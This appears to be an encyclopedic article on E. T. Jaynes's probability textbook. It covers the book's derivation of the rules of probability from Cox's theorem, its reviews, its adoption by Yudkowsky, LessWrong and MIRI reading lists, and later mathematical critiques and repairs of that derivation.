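# E. T. Jaynes's "Probability Theory: The Logic of Science" and its place in rationalist and agent-foundations reading

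## What Jaynes's book argues

*Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* is a textbook by the American physicist Edwin Thompson Jaynes (1922–1998). Cambridge University Press published it in 2003. Jaynes argues that the rules of probability are rules of logic that determine how strongly a person with incomplete information should believe a claim, and that any rival set of rules leads to inconsistency. Most twentieth-century statisticians tied probability to frequencies instead, and Jaynes spends much of the book arguing against them. Outside statistics, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky took the book as a model of rigour, and it became standard reading on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning, and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how highly capable artificial agents should reason and decide.

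### Jaynes and the unfinished manuscript

According to *Probability Theory*, Baierlein's (2004) review of the book in *Physics Today*, Jaynes worked on radar during the Second World War, wrote a thesis on ferroelectricity under Eugene Wigner at Princeton, taught at Stanford for a decade and spent the rest of his working life at Washington University in St. Louis. Physicists knew him for papers that recast statistical mechanics, the theory of systems with very many particles, as a problem of inference from incomplete information. He had meant to specialise in quantum electrodynamics. In a passage quoted in *Maxwell's daemon, the Turing machine, and Jaynes' robot* (Toffoli, 2004), he says he gave it up because he could not look at a quantum-mechanical calculation without feeling "the basic craziness of what we are doing", and he came to think that the solution lay in the foundations of probability.

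Jaynes writes in the preface to *Probability Theory* (2003) that the book began as lectures he gave at Stanford in 1956 on the mathematician George Pólya, who had studied how mathematicians judge conjectures they can't yet prove. Pólya's rules were qualitative, so they didn't specify how much more believable a conjecture becomes when one of its consequences is confirmed. Jaynes found the missing quantities in a 1946 paper by the physicist Richard Cox, and much of the practical method in the work of the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, to whom he dedicated the book. He repeated the lectures at other universities and laboratories until 1970, and kept adding to the notes.

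Drafts of *Probability Theory* circulated on the web in the 1990s. Jaynes (1994) labelled the June 1994 text a "Fragmentary Edition", and Jaynes (1996) used the same label for a version with thirty planned chapters, several of them only titles. The online manuscript reached "cult status", according to *Honesty in Inference* (2004), the shorter version of Toffoli's review, in American Scientist. Before he died in April 1998, Jaynes asked his former student G. Larry Bretthorst to finish the book. Bretthorst decided against writing the missing chapters because readers could not have told his work from Jaynes's. Where Jaynes had typed "much more coming", Bretthorst added exercises that lead the reader to fill the gap. The published book's twenty-two chapters run from sampling and hypothesis tests through the choice of starting probabilities, decision theory and the paradoxes of infinite sets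 to communication theory, and include two on the failings of "orthodox" statistics.

### Probability as extended logic

*Probability Theory* begins with a policeman on a dark street. He hears a burglar alarm, sees a jewellery shop with a broken window, and watches a masked man crawl out of it with a bag of jewels. He concludes at once that the man is dishonest. His conclusion is a good one, but it doesn't follow deductively from what he saw. The man might own the shop and have been on his way home from a masquerade, without his key, when a passing truck threw a stone through the window.

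Jaynes presents deductive logic as resting on two kinds of inference. Given "if A is true, then B is true", a reasoner may infer B from A, or the falsity of A from the falsity of B. Everyday reasoning needs weaker inferences. If rain by ten o'clock implies clouds before ten, then seeing clouds makes rain more plausible without proving it. A policeman who sees a masked man climb through a window and infers that he is guilty is reasoning more weakly still, since guilt does not imply such behaviour but only makes it more likely. Yet the policeman ends up almost certain of the man's guilt. Jaynes wanted a theory of how far each piece of evidence should move a reasoner, with deduction as the limiting case in which everything is certain. He called it "probability theory as extended logic".

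Frequentist statisticians define the probability of an event as the value its frequency approaches over endless repetitions, and they judge a method by how often it errs over repeated use. They interpret "the probability of heads is one-half" as a prediction about a long run of tosses, which makes the number look like a property of the coin. For Jaynes, the statement means that the speaker has no reason to expect heads rather than tails. If the speaker then learns how the coin will be tossed, the probability changes even though the coin does not. Jaynes used the term "mind projection fallacy" for mistaking one's own state of knowledge for a feature of the world.

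In Jaynes's theory, two people with the same information must assign the same probability, so Baierlein places him in an "objective degree-of-belief" school. The wider family is usually called Bayesian, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes. In the preface, Jaynes argued that frequentist methods suit idealised problems with independent repetitions and no relevant earlier knowledge, and that real problems hardly ever meet those conditions. But he also granted that neither approach is universally applicable. A Bayesian calculation requires a model, a list of hypotheses and their starting probabilities. For problems not yet that well formed, he recommended maximum entropy, the rule of choosing the probability distribution that fits what is known and assumes the least beyond it.

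### Testing a box of parts

The fourth chapter, *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* (1995 draft), applies the theory to an invented factory inspection problem. Eleven machines make parts, each filling its own unlabelled box. Ten of them make one defective part in six, and the eleventh makes one in three. An inspector picks a box at random and tests a few parts to judge whether it came from the worst machine (hypothesis A) or one of the other ten (hypothesis B).

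Before any test, A has a probability of 1/11. This is the *prior*, the probability of a hypothesis before the data. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true: for one defective part it is 1/3 under A and 1/6 under B. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis after the data, and Bayes's theorem connects the three:

P(A | data) = P(A) × P(data | A) / P(data)

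The upright bar means "given". The theorem takes one line to prove, because the probability that A and the data are both true equals both P(A) × P(data | A) and P(data) × P(A | data). For one defective part, the overall probability of the data is (1/11 × 1/3) + (10/11 × 1/6), or 2/11. The posterior of A is therefore 1/33 divided by 2/11, which is 1/6. One defective part has raised the probability of A from about 0.09 to about 0.17.

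Odds make the arithmetic easier. The prior odds on A are 1 to 10. Each test multiplies them by a *likelihood ratio*, the number of times more probable the result is under A than under B. A bad part doubles the odds, since 1/3 is twice 1/6; a good part multiplies them by 0.8, the ratio of 2/3 to 5/6. Jaynes then took ten times the base-10 logarithm of the odds and measured evidence in decibels, as engineers measure sound, so that multiplication turns into addition. The inspector starts at −10 decibels, adds about 3 for every bad part and subtracts about 1 for every good one. If the first five parts are all bad, the evidence climbs like this:

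| Bad parts in a row | Evidence for A (decibels, rounded) | Odds on A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 1 to 10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | −7 | 1 to 5 | 0.17 |
| 2 | −4 | 2 to 5 | 0.29 |
| 3 | −1 | 4 to 5 | 0.44 |
| 4 | +2 | 8 to 5 | 0.62 |
| 5 | +5 | 16 to 5 | 0.76 |

Good parts lower the evidence that the box is bad. In Jaynes's example, five of the first twelve parts are bad, which gives −10 + 15 − 7 = −2 decibels, or a probability of about 0.4. The calculation assumes a box so large that removing a few parts does not change the proportion of bad ones left inside. Jaynes suggested rejecting the box once the evidence rises above 0 decibels and accepting it once the evidence falls to −13, but he was clear that such limits depend on the costs of a mistake and of another test, and that probability theory alone cannot supply them.

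The same formula explains the policeman's confidence. Evidence can greatly raise the probability of a hypothesis only if the evidence was improbable beforehand, and policemen almost never see innocent people climb out of jewellers' windows in masks. If they saw this several times a night, they would learn to ignore it.

Jaynes then showed where his own example fails. If the inspector tests fifty parts and all fifty are bad, the rule gives +140 decibels for A, which is near-certainty that a third of the parts are defective. Nobody would believe this. The problem is that the example included only two hypotheses. Jaynes added hypothesis C, that the machine has gone badly wrong and 99 parts in 100 are defective, and gave it a prior of one in a million. C makes no visible difference for the first few bad parts. After seven in a row, the evidence for A peaks at about 10 decibels and begins to fall,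 and after eleven, C is more likely than not. A posterior therefore ranks only the hypotheses that somebody thought to include, and it can be close to certainty just because the list is short.

### The robot and its three desiderata

The factory sums show that the rules of probability are usable. They do not show that a reasoner has to use them, and Jaynes devoted the first two chapters to that stronger claim. To keep clear of arguments about how human brains work, he imagined a robot whose designers choose its rules of reasoning. It considers propositions that are definitely true or false, and it gives each one a *plausibility*, Jaynes's word for a degree of belief that nobody has yet shown to behave like a probability. He wrote (A|C) for the plausibility of A given that C is true. On the design he imposed three conditions, which he called desiderata because they state goals and do not assert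 that anything is the case:

1. Real numbers represent degrees of plausibility. A larger number means a more plausible proposition, and an infinitesimally greater plausibility corresponds to an infinitesimally greater number.
2. The robot's reasoning agrees in direction with common sense. If new information makes A more plausible and leaves the plausibility of B given A unchanged, then "A and B" cannot become less plausible, and "not A" must become less so.
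3. The robot reasons consistently. If it can reach a conclusion by several routes, all of them lead to the same result; it uses all the relevant evidence it has; and it represents equivalent states of knowledge by equivalent plausibilities.

Jaynes used real numbers because a machine has to store its plausibilities as some physical quantity, such as a voltage. He did not assert that degrees of belief in human minds have a unique numerical measure. A reader who dislikes the robot may design another. He aimed the argument at readers who examine the three conditions and would not want to break any of them.

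### From the desiderata to the product rule

Jaynes presents a version of Cox's theorem, which states that any real-valued measure of plausibility meeting certain conditions can be rescaled to obey the rules of probability. Mathematicians have disputed several steps of his argument, which is outlined below.

Take the plausibility that A and B are both true, given background information C. What should it depend on? The separate plausibilities of A and of B will not do. It is quite plausible that the next person one meets has a blue left eye, and quite plausible that the person has a brown right eye, but hardly plausible that both are true. For blue eyes and black hair the separate plausibilities might be much the same, and the combination is perfectly ordinary. The robot has to know how B bears on A. It can decide first whether B is true, and then, accepting B, whether A is true, which suggests

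(AB|C) = F[(B|C), (A|BC)]

for some function F still to be found. There are eleven ways to build the left-hand side from two or more of the four available plausibilities. The engineer Myron Tribus went through them in 1969 and found that all but two offend common sense in some extreme case; the survivors are the formula above and its twin with A and B exchanged. Common sense also requires F to be continuous and to increase when either of its arguments does, except where the other argument stands for impossibility.

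Now add a proposition. The robot can work out the plausibility of "A and B and C", given D, by treating "B and C" as a single unit or by treating "A and B" as one. Consistency demands the same answer. Writing x, y and z for the three plausibilities involved, the demand becomes

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

which mathematicians call the associativity equation. It is more restrictive than it looks. Averaging fails: if F(x, y) is (x + y)/2, the left side gives z a weight of one half and the right side gives it a quarter. Multiplication passes. So does addition, though addition is only multiplication on a logarithmic scale. Taking the smaller of the two numbers satisfies the equation as well, but then a rise in the larger number changes nothing, and the requirement that F increase in both arguments excludes it.

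Cox's proof, which Jaynes reproduces, assumes that F has derivatives. Differentiate the equation with respect to x and to y, divide one result by the other, and write G(x, y) for the ratio of F's two partial derivatives. The product G(x, y) G(y, z) then turns out not to depend on y. That can happen only if G(x, y) has the form r H(x)/H(y), with r a constant and H some function of one variable. Integration gives a function w for which w(F(x, y)) equals w(x) times w(y) to the power r, and putting this back into the associativity equation forces r to be 1. The conclusion is that every acceptable F is multiplication in disguise:

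w(AB|C) = w(A|BC) × w(B|C)

This is the product rule. The mathematician János Aczél reached the same general solution in 1966 without assuming derivatives, in an eleven-page proof. The ends of the plausibility scale follow from the rule. If A is certain given C, then "A and B" is as plausible as B, so certainty must have the value 1. By a similar argument, impossibility can be either 0 or infinity. Each convention is the reciprocal of the other, and Jaynes chose 0.

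### Negation, and the first actual numbers

A proposition and its denial cannot vary independently. The value w for "not A" must be some decreasing function S of the value for A, with S(0) = 1 and S(1) = 0. Many curves run between those two points. But "A and B" is the same proposition as "B and A", and the robot can use S and the product rule to compute its value starting from either end. For the two results to agree in every case, S has to satisfy

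x S(S(y)/x) = y S(S(x)/y)

and the only solutions with the right end points are S(x) = (1 − xᵐ)^(1/m), where m is any positive number. Put differently, the m-th powers of the values for A and for "not A" add up to 1. The product rule survives when every value in it is raised to the same power, so Jaynes could define p as wᵐ, and m disappears:

p(A|C) + p(not A|C) = 1

That is the sum rule. Together with the product rule, it covers all of propositional logic, because every combination of propositions can be built from "and" and "not". The formula for "A or B", which adds the two probabilities and subtracts the probability that both are true, follows in a few more lines.

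So far the robot knows how plausibilities constrain one another but has no number to start from. Jaynes got the first numbers from symmetry. Suppose exactly one of n propositions is true, and the robot's information gives no reason to favour any of them. If two propositions swap labels, the robot's state of knowledge is the same as before, so by the third desideratum it must give each label the same value it had before. But those two labels now refer to each other's propositions, so the two propositions must have equal values. The same argument applies to every pair, and since the n values add up to 1, each is 1/n. An urn with ten balls, three of them black, then gives 3/10 for drawing a black one, and the eleven unlabelled boxes give the inspector's prior of 1/11.

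Jaynes also concluded from this result that the information fixes p, whatever scale of plausibility the robot's designers began with. He could therefore drop the original plausibilities and call the quantities p probabilities. He compared this choice to using the Kelvin scale in physics, which is no more correct than other temperature scales but makes the laws simplest.

Jaynes acknowledged limits to these results. The theorems apply to finite sets of propositions, and he allowed infinite sets only as the limits of finite ones. He did not prove that the rules of probability are consistent. He claimed that any other rules that represent plausibility by real numbers, and differ from these in content, will violate one of the desiderata. Symmetry yields numbers only where the information gives no reason to favor one case over another. Jaynes called translating richer information into probabilities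 an open-ended problem, and one of the most important in current research.

### The reviews of 2004

In *A Frequentist Does This, A Bayesian That*, the statistician Diaconis (2004) wrote that he had been reading copies of the manuscript for more than thirty years. As a graduate student, he had asked a professor how frequentists and Bayesians differ and got a long philosophical answer he could not follow. Jaynes gave him simple problems worked both ways. Diaconis called the book the best introduction to Bayesian statistics he knew and praised its constant attention to foundations. He also found it mathematically unsophisticated and "wonderfully out of date", with nothing on the Gibbs sampler or the other computational methods that had transformed Bayesian practice over the previous twenty years. The tone made him want to yell at Jaynes, but he liked the book partly for that reason.

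Toffoli thought the book's polemics had lost part of their purpose, since being a Bayesian no longer took courage and younger students hardly knew there had been a dispute. He complained that the index was skimpy, and noted with some surprise that Jaynes, who championed maximum entropy, devoted barely thirty of some seven hundred pages to it.

The reviews are weaker evidence for the derivation itself than their warmth suggests. Diaconis calls Cox's axioms "appealing", and Toffoli lists the desiderata and reports that the Bayesian machinery follows from them, but neither examines the steps. Baierlein was already persuaded when he came to the book. Forty years earlier, a review by Jaynes had sent him to Cox's own short book, which changed his view of probability. He found Jaynes's derivations typically far more compelling than the orthodox ones and disputed only a handful of assertions in more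 than six hundred pages. But he doubted that the book would serve as the textbook or reference work Jaynes had hoped for, because it lacks a textbook's concision and a busy researcher would need too long to get through the preliminaries. He thought the likelier readers were curious graduate students and professors on sabbatical.

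## How the book became standard reading for Yudkowsky, LessWrong and MIRI

People who wanted to build safe AI, a group Baierlein had not mentioned, also began reading the book, mainly because of Yudkowsky. He co-founded MIRI, then under another name, in 2000. Between 2006 and 2009 he wrote the Sequences, several hundred essays on reasoning that he later collected as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. In a few of them he described how Jaynes had influenced him.

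### Yudkowsky's account

Yudkowsky writes in *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008) that he was a Bayesian before he knew the word. Someone had asked him a version of an old puzzle in which a mathematician remarks that she has two children and that at least one is a boy, and the question is how probable it is that both are boys.

Four kinds of family are equally likely: two boys, two girls, or one of each in either order. If somebody had asked the mother whether she had a boy and she had said yes, that would rule out only two girls, and the probability of two boys would be 1/3. But nobody asked, and a mother of one boy and one girl might as easily have mentioned the girl, so Yudkowsky gave her an even chance of mentioning the boy. The probability that she has two boys and mentions a boy is then 1/4. The probability that she has one of each and mentions the boy is 1/2 × 1/2, which is also 1/4.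 The probability of two boys, given her remark, is therefore 1/2. The other person told him that this was the Bayesian answer, and that orthodox statisticians would say 1/3 because nobody can know how likely she was to choose one remark over the other. Yudkowsky replied that they had assumed a probability anyway, since their answer requires a mother of one boy and one girl to mention the boy with probability 1.

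At that stage Yudkowsky still thought of Bayes's theorem as one handy technique among many. Jaynes changed his mind by presenting probability as "The Rules, inviolable on pain of paradox". People might have to approximate the rules, but they would lose something each time. Yudkowsky was struck by how Jaynes would do a calculation in several ways to show that legitimate methods agree, then find the faulty step in someone else's conflicting answer.

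In *The Level Above Mine* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls lending the book to a friend, who compared Jaynes to a thousand-year-old vampire, a creature that grows more powerful with age in fantasy fiction. The nickname stuck on LessWrong. Yudkowsky wrote that he wanted to master artificial intelligence and "reflectivity", a system's capacity to reason about itself, as thoroughly as Jaynes had mastered probability, but had not done so. He could argue forcefully, but that was "not the same as writing out the equations and saying: DONE."

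He applied this standard to his own plans for "Friendly AI", his term for an AI that reliably acts for humanity's good. Other people had offered him many such plans, and no two agreed. When they said they couldn't see why a plan would fail, he thought they were only reporting their ignorance, and he came to think he had been doing the same. From then on he would accept only a design he understood well enough to see why nothing else would do. None of his earlier theories met this standard, so he threw them out. He began to study probability and decision theory, the theory of rational choice, hoping to extend both to agents that reason about and modify themselves.

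This account is Yudkowsky's own recollection, and he couldn't remember whether he read Jaynes before or after he recognised his mistakes. He also credited psychologists' research on biased judgement and Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic networks. The step from probability to AI design is an aspiration. Jaynes had a theorem to support his claim that no other rules would meet his conditions, but Yudkowsky had no such theorem for safe AI and gave no reason to expect one.

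### Laws and tools

Yudkowsky argued that probability is a law in *Beautiful Probability* (2008). He also presented the opposing argument, that the world is messy and exact Bayesian calculations are often too long for any computer. On this view, a statistician with many methods, each suited to some problems, would seem better equipped than one who insists on a single formula.

Yudkowsky answers with an analogy from thermodynamics. A Carnot engine is an imaginary engine that turns heat into work as efficiently as the second law of thermodynamics allows. Between a heat source at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin, for example, it converts half the heat. Nobody could build a Carnot engine that would power a car, but the same limit applies to every car engine, and an engineer who knows the limit can get closer to it. Yudkowsky thinks of probability theory in the same way. People can seldom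 carry out the exact calculation, but he argues that a shortcut gives good answers only to the extent that they approximate the exact ones.

He gives linear regression as an example. In its simplest form, a statistician fits a straight line to data by choosing the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The recipe makes no mention of a prior. But Bayes's theorem picks out the same line as the most probable one, if the errors follow a bell curve and every slope was equally probable beforehand. Statisticians often predict better when they "regularise", which means adding a penalty for steep slopes. This too has a Bayesian counterpart. Let w be the slope, let the errors have variance σ², and let the prior for w be a bell curve around zero with variance τ². The most probable w is then the one that minimises

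(sum of squared errors) + (σ²/τ²) × w²

The second term is the penalty. Yudkowsky's view is that a statistician who adjusts it by trial and error is looking for a good prior without calling it a prior.

He compares his opponents to people who look at the cubes 1, 8, 27, 64, 125, take the differences between neighbours, get 7, 19, 37, 61, and decide that life isn't always neat. If they took differences twice more, they would get 6 every time.

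Yudkowsky relies on Cox's theorem to establish a law for all methods, since two regression methods can't establish one. If every measure of uncertainty that meets Cox's conditions is probability on another scale, anyone who reasons differently must break one of the conditions. He adds that such a person is open to a "Dutch book", a combination of bets that loses money whatever happens. He concedes that another method may take less computation, and may even be more accurate if it draws on knowledge the Bayesian left out, but that gain in accuracy disappears once the Bayesian includes the knowledge. He uses the same reasoning against statistical tests whose results depend on when a researcher had planned to stop collecting data.

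### The mind projection fallacy

The Sequences also took the mind projection fallacy from Jaynes and used it widely. In *Probability Theory as Logic* (1990), Jaynes says the idea came to him in late 1987, after forty years of vague discomfort with arguments in physics and statistics. He describes two forms of the error. In the first, people treat something they have imagined as a real property of nature, as he thought statisticians did when they tested data for "randomness". In the second, they mistake their own ignorance for a fact about nature and conclude that there is no cause because they know of none. He saw the second form in the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics, whose supporters deny that individual quantum events have underlying causes.

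His worked example concerns a detector that registers counts at an average rate λ. Suppose it has registered ten counts in ten minutes (the numbers here are illustrative). How many came in the first four? Each count could equally well have fallen anywhere in the ten minutes, so each has a 4/10 chance of falling in the first four. Writing n₁ for the early counts and n₂ for the total,

P(n₁ | n₂) = [n₂! / (n₁! (n₂ − n₁)!)] × 0.4^n₁ × 0.6^(n₂ − n₁)

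The expected number is four. The rate λ does not appear in the formula, so learning it now would not improve the estimate, although λ is all one needs to predict future counts. Later counts cannot cause earlier ones, but knowing the total still changes the probabilities a sensible person gives to the earlier number. A conditional probability therefore describes what a person may infer from one fact about another, whether or not the first influences the second. The example does not depend on Jaynes's views on quantum mechanics, which few physicists shared.

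Yudkowsky usually describes the same distinction as one between map and territory. In *Beautiful Probability* he applies it to approximation. No engineer can calculate the airflow over a Boeing 747 atom by atom, so the engineer's map is simplified, but the aeroplane is still made of atoms.

### MIRI's reading lists

MIRI's lists turned Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for Jaynes into something like a syllabus. Louie Helm's *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (2013) covers twenty-two university subjects, from cognitive science to category theory. The course descriptions don't mention Jaynes, but the entry on Bayesian modelling makes the law-versus-tool argument more combatively. Helm warns that students who choose frequentism are "deviating from a knowably correct framework", and that frequentist methods are right only as far as they agree with Bayesian ones. A student who followed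 the list, which also includes the Sequences, would have seen Jaynes's conclusion presented as settled fact.

Nate Soares, who had come to MIRI through that list, wrote its replacement, *A Guide to MIRI's Research*. He counts probability theory among the basics because it is "central to an understanding of rational agency", and he assigns Jaynes's first four chapters, which cover the desiderata, the derivation, drawing balls from urns, and the box of parts. Later, in a part on reasoning about consequences that one hasn't had time to work out, he suggests supplementing those chapters with chapters 1, 5, 6 and 9 of William Feller's *An Introduction to Probability Theory and Its Applications*. Feller's book was a standard mathematical textbook, and he was one of the orthodox authors Jaynes attacked. Soares evidently thought that Jaynes alone did not supply enough mathematics. He also told readers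 to replace or skip any book they disliked.

The guide breaks the research that Yudkowsky had set himself into a list of unsolved problems. One is how an agent should learn about a world that contains the agent itself. Another is what it means to ask what would happen if an agent chose differently, when that agent is a deterministic program. These questions don't arise for the robot in Jaynes's book, so for MIRI's recruits the book was preparation for the research.

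MIRI has only lightly updated the guide since 2015, and two notes at the top, neither of which mentions Jaynes, now send newcomers elsewhere. The March 2019 note directs software engineers to MIRI's workshops, which require no prior reading. It directs people interested in theory to "Embedded Agency", an introduction to agent foundations (the mathematical study of how an ideal or highly capable agent should reason and decide), and suggests the older references for topics they want to pursue further. It also quotes the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant, who advised students to learn enough mathematics "to understand all fixed point theorems", which state when a transformation must leave some point unchanged. The June 2022 note recommends a field guide, a post on becoming an independent researcher and a set of recorded MIRI conversations.

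### How much of it to read

LessWrong's readers have long disagreed about who should read the book. In *The buildup to Jaynes?*, a forum discussion, somebody rereading the Sequences asked what mathematics the book requires. One reply recommended an introductory statistics text, then John Kruschke's *Doing Bayesian Data Analysis*, then Jaynes. Another reader, who had learned classical statistics first, found it a set of "recipes without real justification" and wished for the reverse order. A former physics student stopped after two and a half chapters, having spent several days proving that an urn with three red balls and seven black ones gives a red ball with probability 3/10. This reader thought the effort worthwhile for anyone thrilled that a few assumptions determine the laws of probability, but not for somebody who wanted to win at poker. The same reader added that Jaynes was the right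 choice for LessWrong "street cred". An engineer with a minor in mathematics needed further courses to follow the details, and warned of errors in the text and a blustering tone.

Several readers who wanted to analyse data preferred *Bayesian Data Analysis*, by Andrew Gelman and colleagues, for its practical techniques and applied exercises. They still recommended Jaynes's opening chapters for the reasons behind the methods. One contributor to the discussion, however, urged people to read Jaynes's whole book.

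Refsgaard and dentalperson (2023), in *E.T. Jaynes Probability Theory*, call the book a foundational text for rationalists and judge its target audience to be graduate physics students. They summarised the first six chapters without the integrals and admitted they did not fully follow the derivation of the product rule. One of them, a biochemist, told a commenter that one can skim the mathematics, enjoy the philosophy and take Jaynes's word for what the mathematics shows. But the claim that probability is a law depends on the derivation, so a reader who skips it has to take that claim on trust. Some forum members looked harder at the mathematics, and two of the 21 posts on LessWrong's *ET Jaynes* page are about whether mathematicians have refuted Cox's theorem or repaired it.

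The fifth chapter, which Soares did not assign, is much easier. An online essay, *Probability theory: The Logic of Science - a biased review*, calls it "the seeds of CFAR curriculum", after the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran reasoning workshops. The chapter covers claims of telepathy, evidence in court, and why the same news can push two people's opinions further apart. The reviewer also warns that the book is less complete in its second half. For example, Jaynes introduces the bell curve as the maximum-entropy distribution for a known mean and variance, but apparently never derives it that way.

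### Agent-foundations guides in 2025 and 2026

Agent-foundations researchers no longer agree on whether students need the book. John Wentworth, who works on theories of agency, gives it its own heading in his *Study Guide* (2021). He knows of no substitute and thinks other books on Bayesian probability look sloppy beside it. He read the whole book and recommends reading at least chapters 1 to 4 and chapter 20, on comparing models. A student can take an ordinary probability course first, as he did. Wentworth cautions that researchers' recommendations vary wildly and tend to follow their own paths.

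Vanessa Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* omits Jaynes. Kosoy studies what an agent can provably learn about its environment. She keeps the list more or less up to date for the junior researchers she supervises, and a January 2026 call for applicants to her mentorship programme still linked to it. For probability, she recommends chapters 4 to 6 of Rick Durrett's *Probability: Theory and Examples*, a graduate text based on measure theory, the mathematics of assigning sizes to sets, including infinite ones. Jaynes did not use measure theory. According to the *biased review*, he apologised to mathematicians for this in a 1974 draft and promised to use it once he found a real application that needed it, but the published book omits the apology.

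Another guide, the Moonshot Alignment Program's *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, which was online in October 2025, lists "providing frequentist rather than just Bayesian guarantees" among its key challenges. In learning theory, a Bayesian guarantee typically covers an agent's average performance over the environments its prior allows for, weighted by their probability. A frequentist guarantee covers every environment in some class, including those with very low prior probability. Jaynes thought such guarantees were less important, and in his 1990 paper he called long-run performance a "lesser problem" than drawing the best conclusion from the data at hand.

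## Whether the mathematics makes probability the only logic of belief

Yudkowsky called probability a law because Cox's theorem seemed to leave no alternative to it, but the proof in Jaynes's book has a gap. Mathematicians have closed the gap in several ways, each of which needs an assumption that Jaynes did not state. Critics also dispute how much of logic the theorem covers and whether maximum entropy follows from the same principles.

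### A counterexample with twelve propositions

Jaynes's derivation of the product rule depends on the associativity equation, F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)), where F combines two plausibilities into one. In *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (1999), Joseph Halpern constructed a set of plausibilities that meets conditions as strong as Cox's but violates the equation.

Suppose that exactly one of twelve propositions is true. Halpern sorts them into four groups of three and gives each proposition a weight. He then computes plausibilities as one would probabilities, by dividing the weight of the propositions in question by the weight of all those still possible. The one exception is that he moves a tiny weight δ from the fourth group's first member to its second whenever all three of its members are still possible. He also scales the groups by different powers of ten, which cancel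 within a group and don't appear below.

| Group | Weights | First member, given that it is the first or second | First or second, given the group | First, given the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 2 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 3 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 4 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F has to turn the two middle plausibilities into the last one. There are two ways to combine 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 in that order. Starting with the first pair gives F(3/5, 5/11) = 3/11 by row 1, and then F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19 by row 3. Starting with the second pair gives F(5/11, 11/19) = 5/19 by row 2, and then F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19 by row 4. The results differ, so F is not associative.

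No rescaling can turn these plausibilities into probabilities, because F would then be multiplication on the new scale, and multiplication is associative while F is not. Halpern proves that a smooth F still fits every case that arises and increases in both arguments except at impossibility. For any fixed body of evidence, the plausibilities also add like ordinary probabilities, so those of a proposition and its denial sum to 1. They stop behaving like probabilities only when one moves from one body of evidence to another.

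Jaynes's argument from consistency does not rule this out. It shows only that F is associative for three numbers that occur together in a single chain of propositions, each judged on the assumption that the next is true. In Halpern's example, 3/5 and 5/11 occur together in the first group, and 5/11 and 11/19 in the second, but no chain contains all three. The rest of the proof needs F to be associative for every x, y and z, or at least for values packed so closely that continuity fills the gaps. A finite set of propositions has only finitely many plausibilities, too few to meet this requirement. But Jaynes insisted that "every problem must start with such finite-set probabilities", so his proof fails for the sets he wanted to start from. Terenin and Draper (2015), in *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, state that the proof "as written is incorrect".

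Halpern at first accused Cox of the same oversight. Paul Snow then pointed out that Cox had openly assumed in 1946 that F is associative for all numbers. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, accepts the correction but thinks it makes the theorem less persuasive. If F is associative and smooth enough, it is already multiplication on another scale, so Cox had assumed most of what he wanted to prove. Halpern still thinks probability has many other justifications, and he does not conclude that people should give it up.

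### Repairs and their price

The mathematician Jeff Paris published a rigorous proof in 1994 that adds a density condition. For any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of propositions must have plausibilities arbitrarily close to them. This condition supplies the missing triples, but only an infinite domain can satisfy it. Paris's theorem therefore does not apply to a pair of dice, which has 36 outcomes and so only finitely many plausibilities.

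Adding an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses to the dice problem gets around this, because the tosses provide as many intermediate plausibilities as the proof needs. Halpern objects that a reasoner must then hold opinions about tosses that nobody cares about. He finds another version closer to what Cox and Jaynes had in mind, in which every problem is finite and the same F applies to all of them. A plausibility of 3/5 therefore means the same thing in every problem. Some other finite problem will contain a chain with values very close to 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19, which rules out Halpern's F. But this version still excludes anyone whose beliefs come in only a few grades, such as "unlikely", "even" and "likely".

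Terenin and Draper replace density with an axiom about repeated events. Rules that work for one roll of the dice must also work for two separate rolls, with the same F combining the results. Any three plausibilities from a problem can then appear in one chain, each taken from a separate copy of the problem. Further repetitions fill in the scale, because an uncertain event is less plausible the more times it must happen. Their theorem covers finite problems, including the dice. They also assume a form of continuity, which extends the sum rule to infinite lists of mutually exclusive propositions, a result that Jaynes's version did not establish. They note that repetition, the central idea of the frequentist account of probability, is enough to repair a theorem that Jaynes used against frequentists.

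Van Horn (2017), in *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning*, does without F altogether. He asks what a measure of plausibility must be like if it extends propositional logic. He writes all the background information into a premise X and sets four requirements:

1. Replacing a statement or premise with a logically equivalent one does not change a plausibility.
2. Neither does introducing a new symbol as an abbreviation.
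3. Neither does adding consistent information that has no symbols in common with the question or the premise.
4. If X shows that A implies B but not that B implies A, then B is strictly more plausible than A.

The proof works by counting. Suppose X allows n combinations of true and false, and A is true in m of them. Van Horn introduces a symbol for each combination, which turns any question about A into whether one of the first m of n exclusive possibilities is true. A's plausibility can therefore depend only on m and n. He then adds an unrelated choice among k alternatives, which multiplies both m and n by k without changing the plausibility, so only the ratio m/n matters. The fourth requirement makes larger ratios more plausible. Plausibility is therefore m/n on some scale, and the sum and product rules follow.

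Van Horn applies this to an old puzzle. One box has gold coins in both its drawers, one has silver in both, and one has a gold coin and a silver coin. The boxes are in an unknown order. Somebody opens the first drawer of the middle box and finds gold, and the problem is to find the probability that the other drawer also has gold. Six arrangements of the coins are still possible, and in four of them the middle box has two gold coins, so the answer is 2/3. The tempting answer of 1/2 comes from counting only the two kinds of box that the middle one could be, which leaves out information about the other boxes.

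Van Horn argues that Halpern's counterexample depends on using a different plausibility function for each problem. He says that logic has only one consequence relation, so an extension of logic should have only one plausibility function, and the premise should state everything specific to a problem. This seems a fair reading of Jaynes, but it requires the premise to include a great deal.

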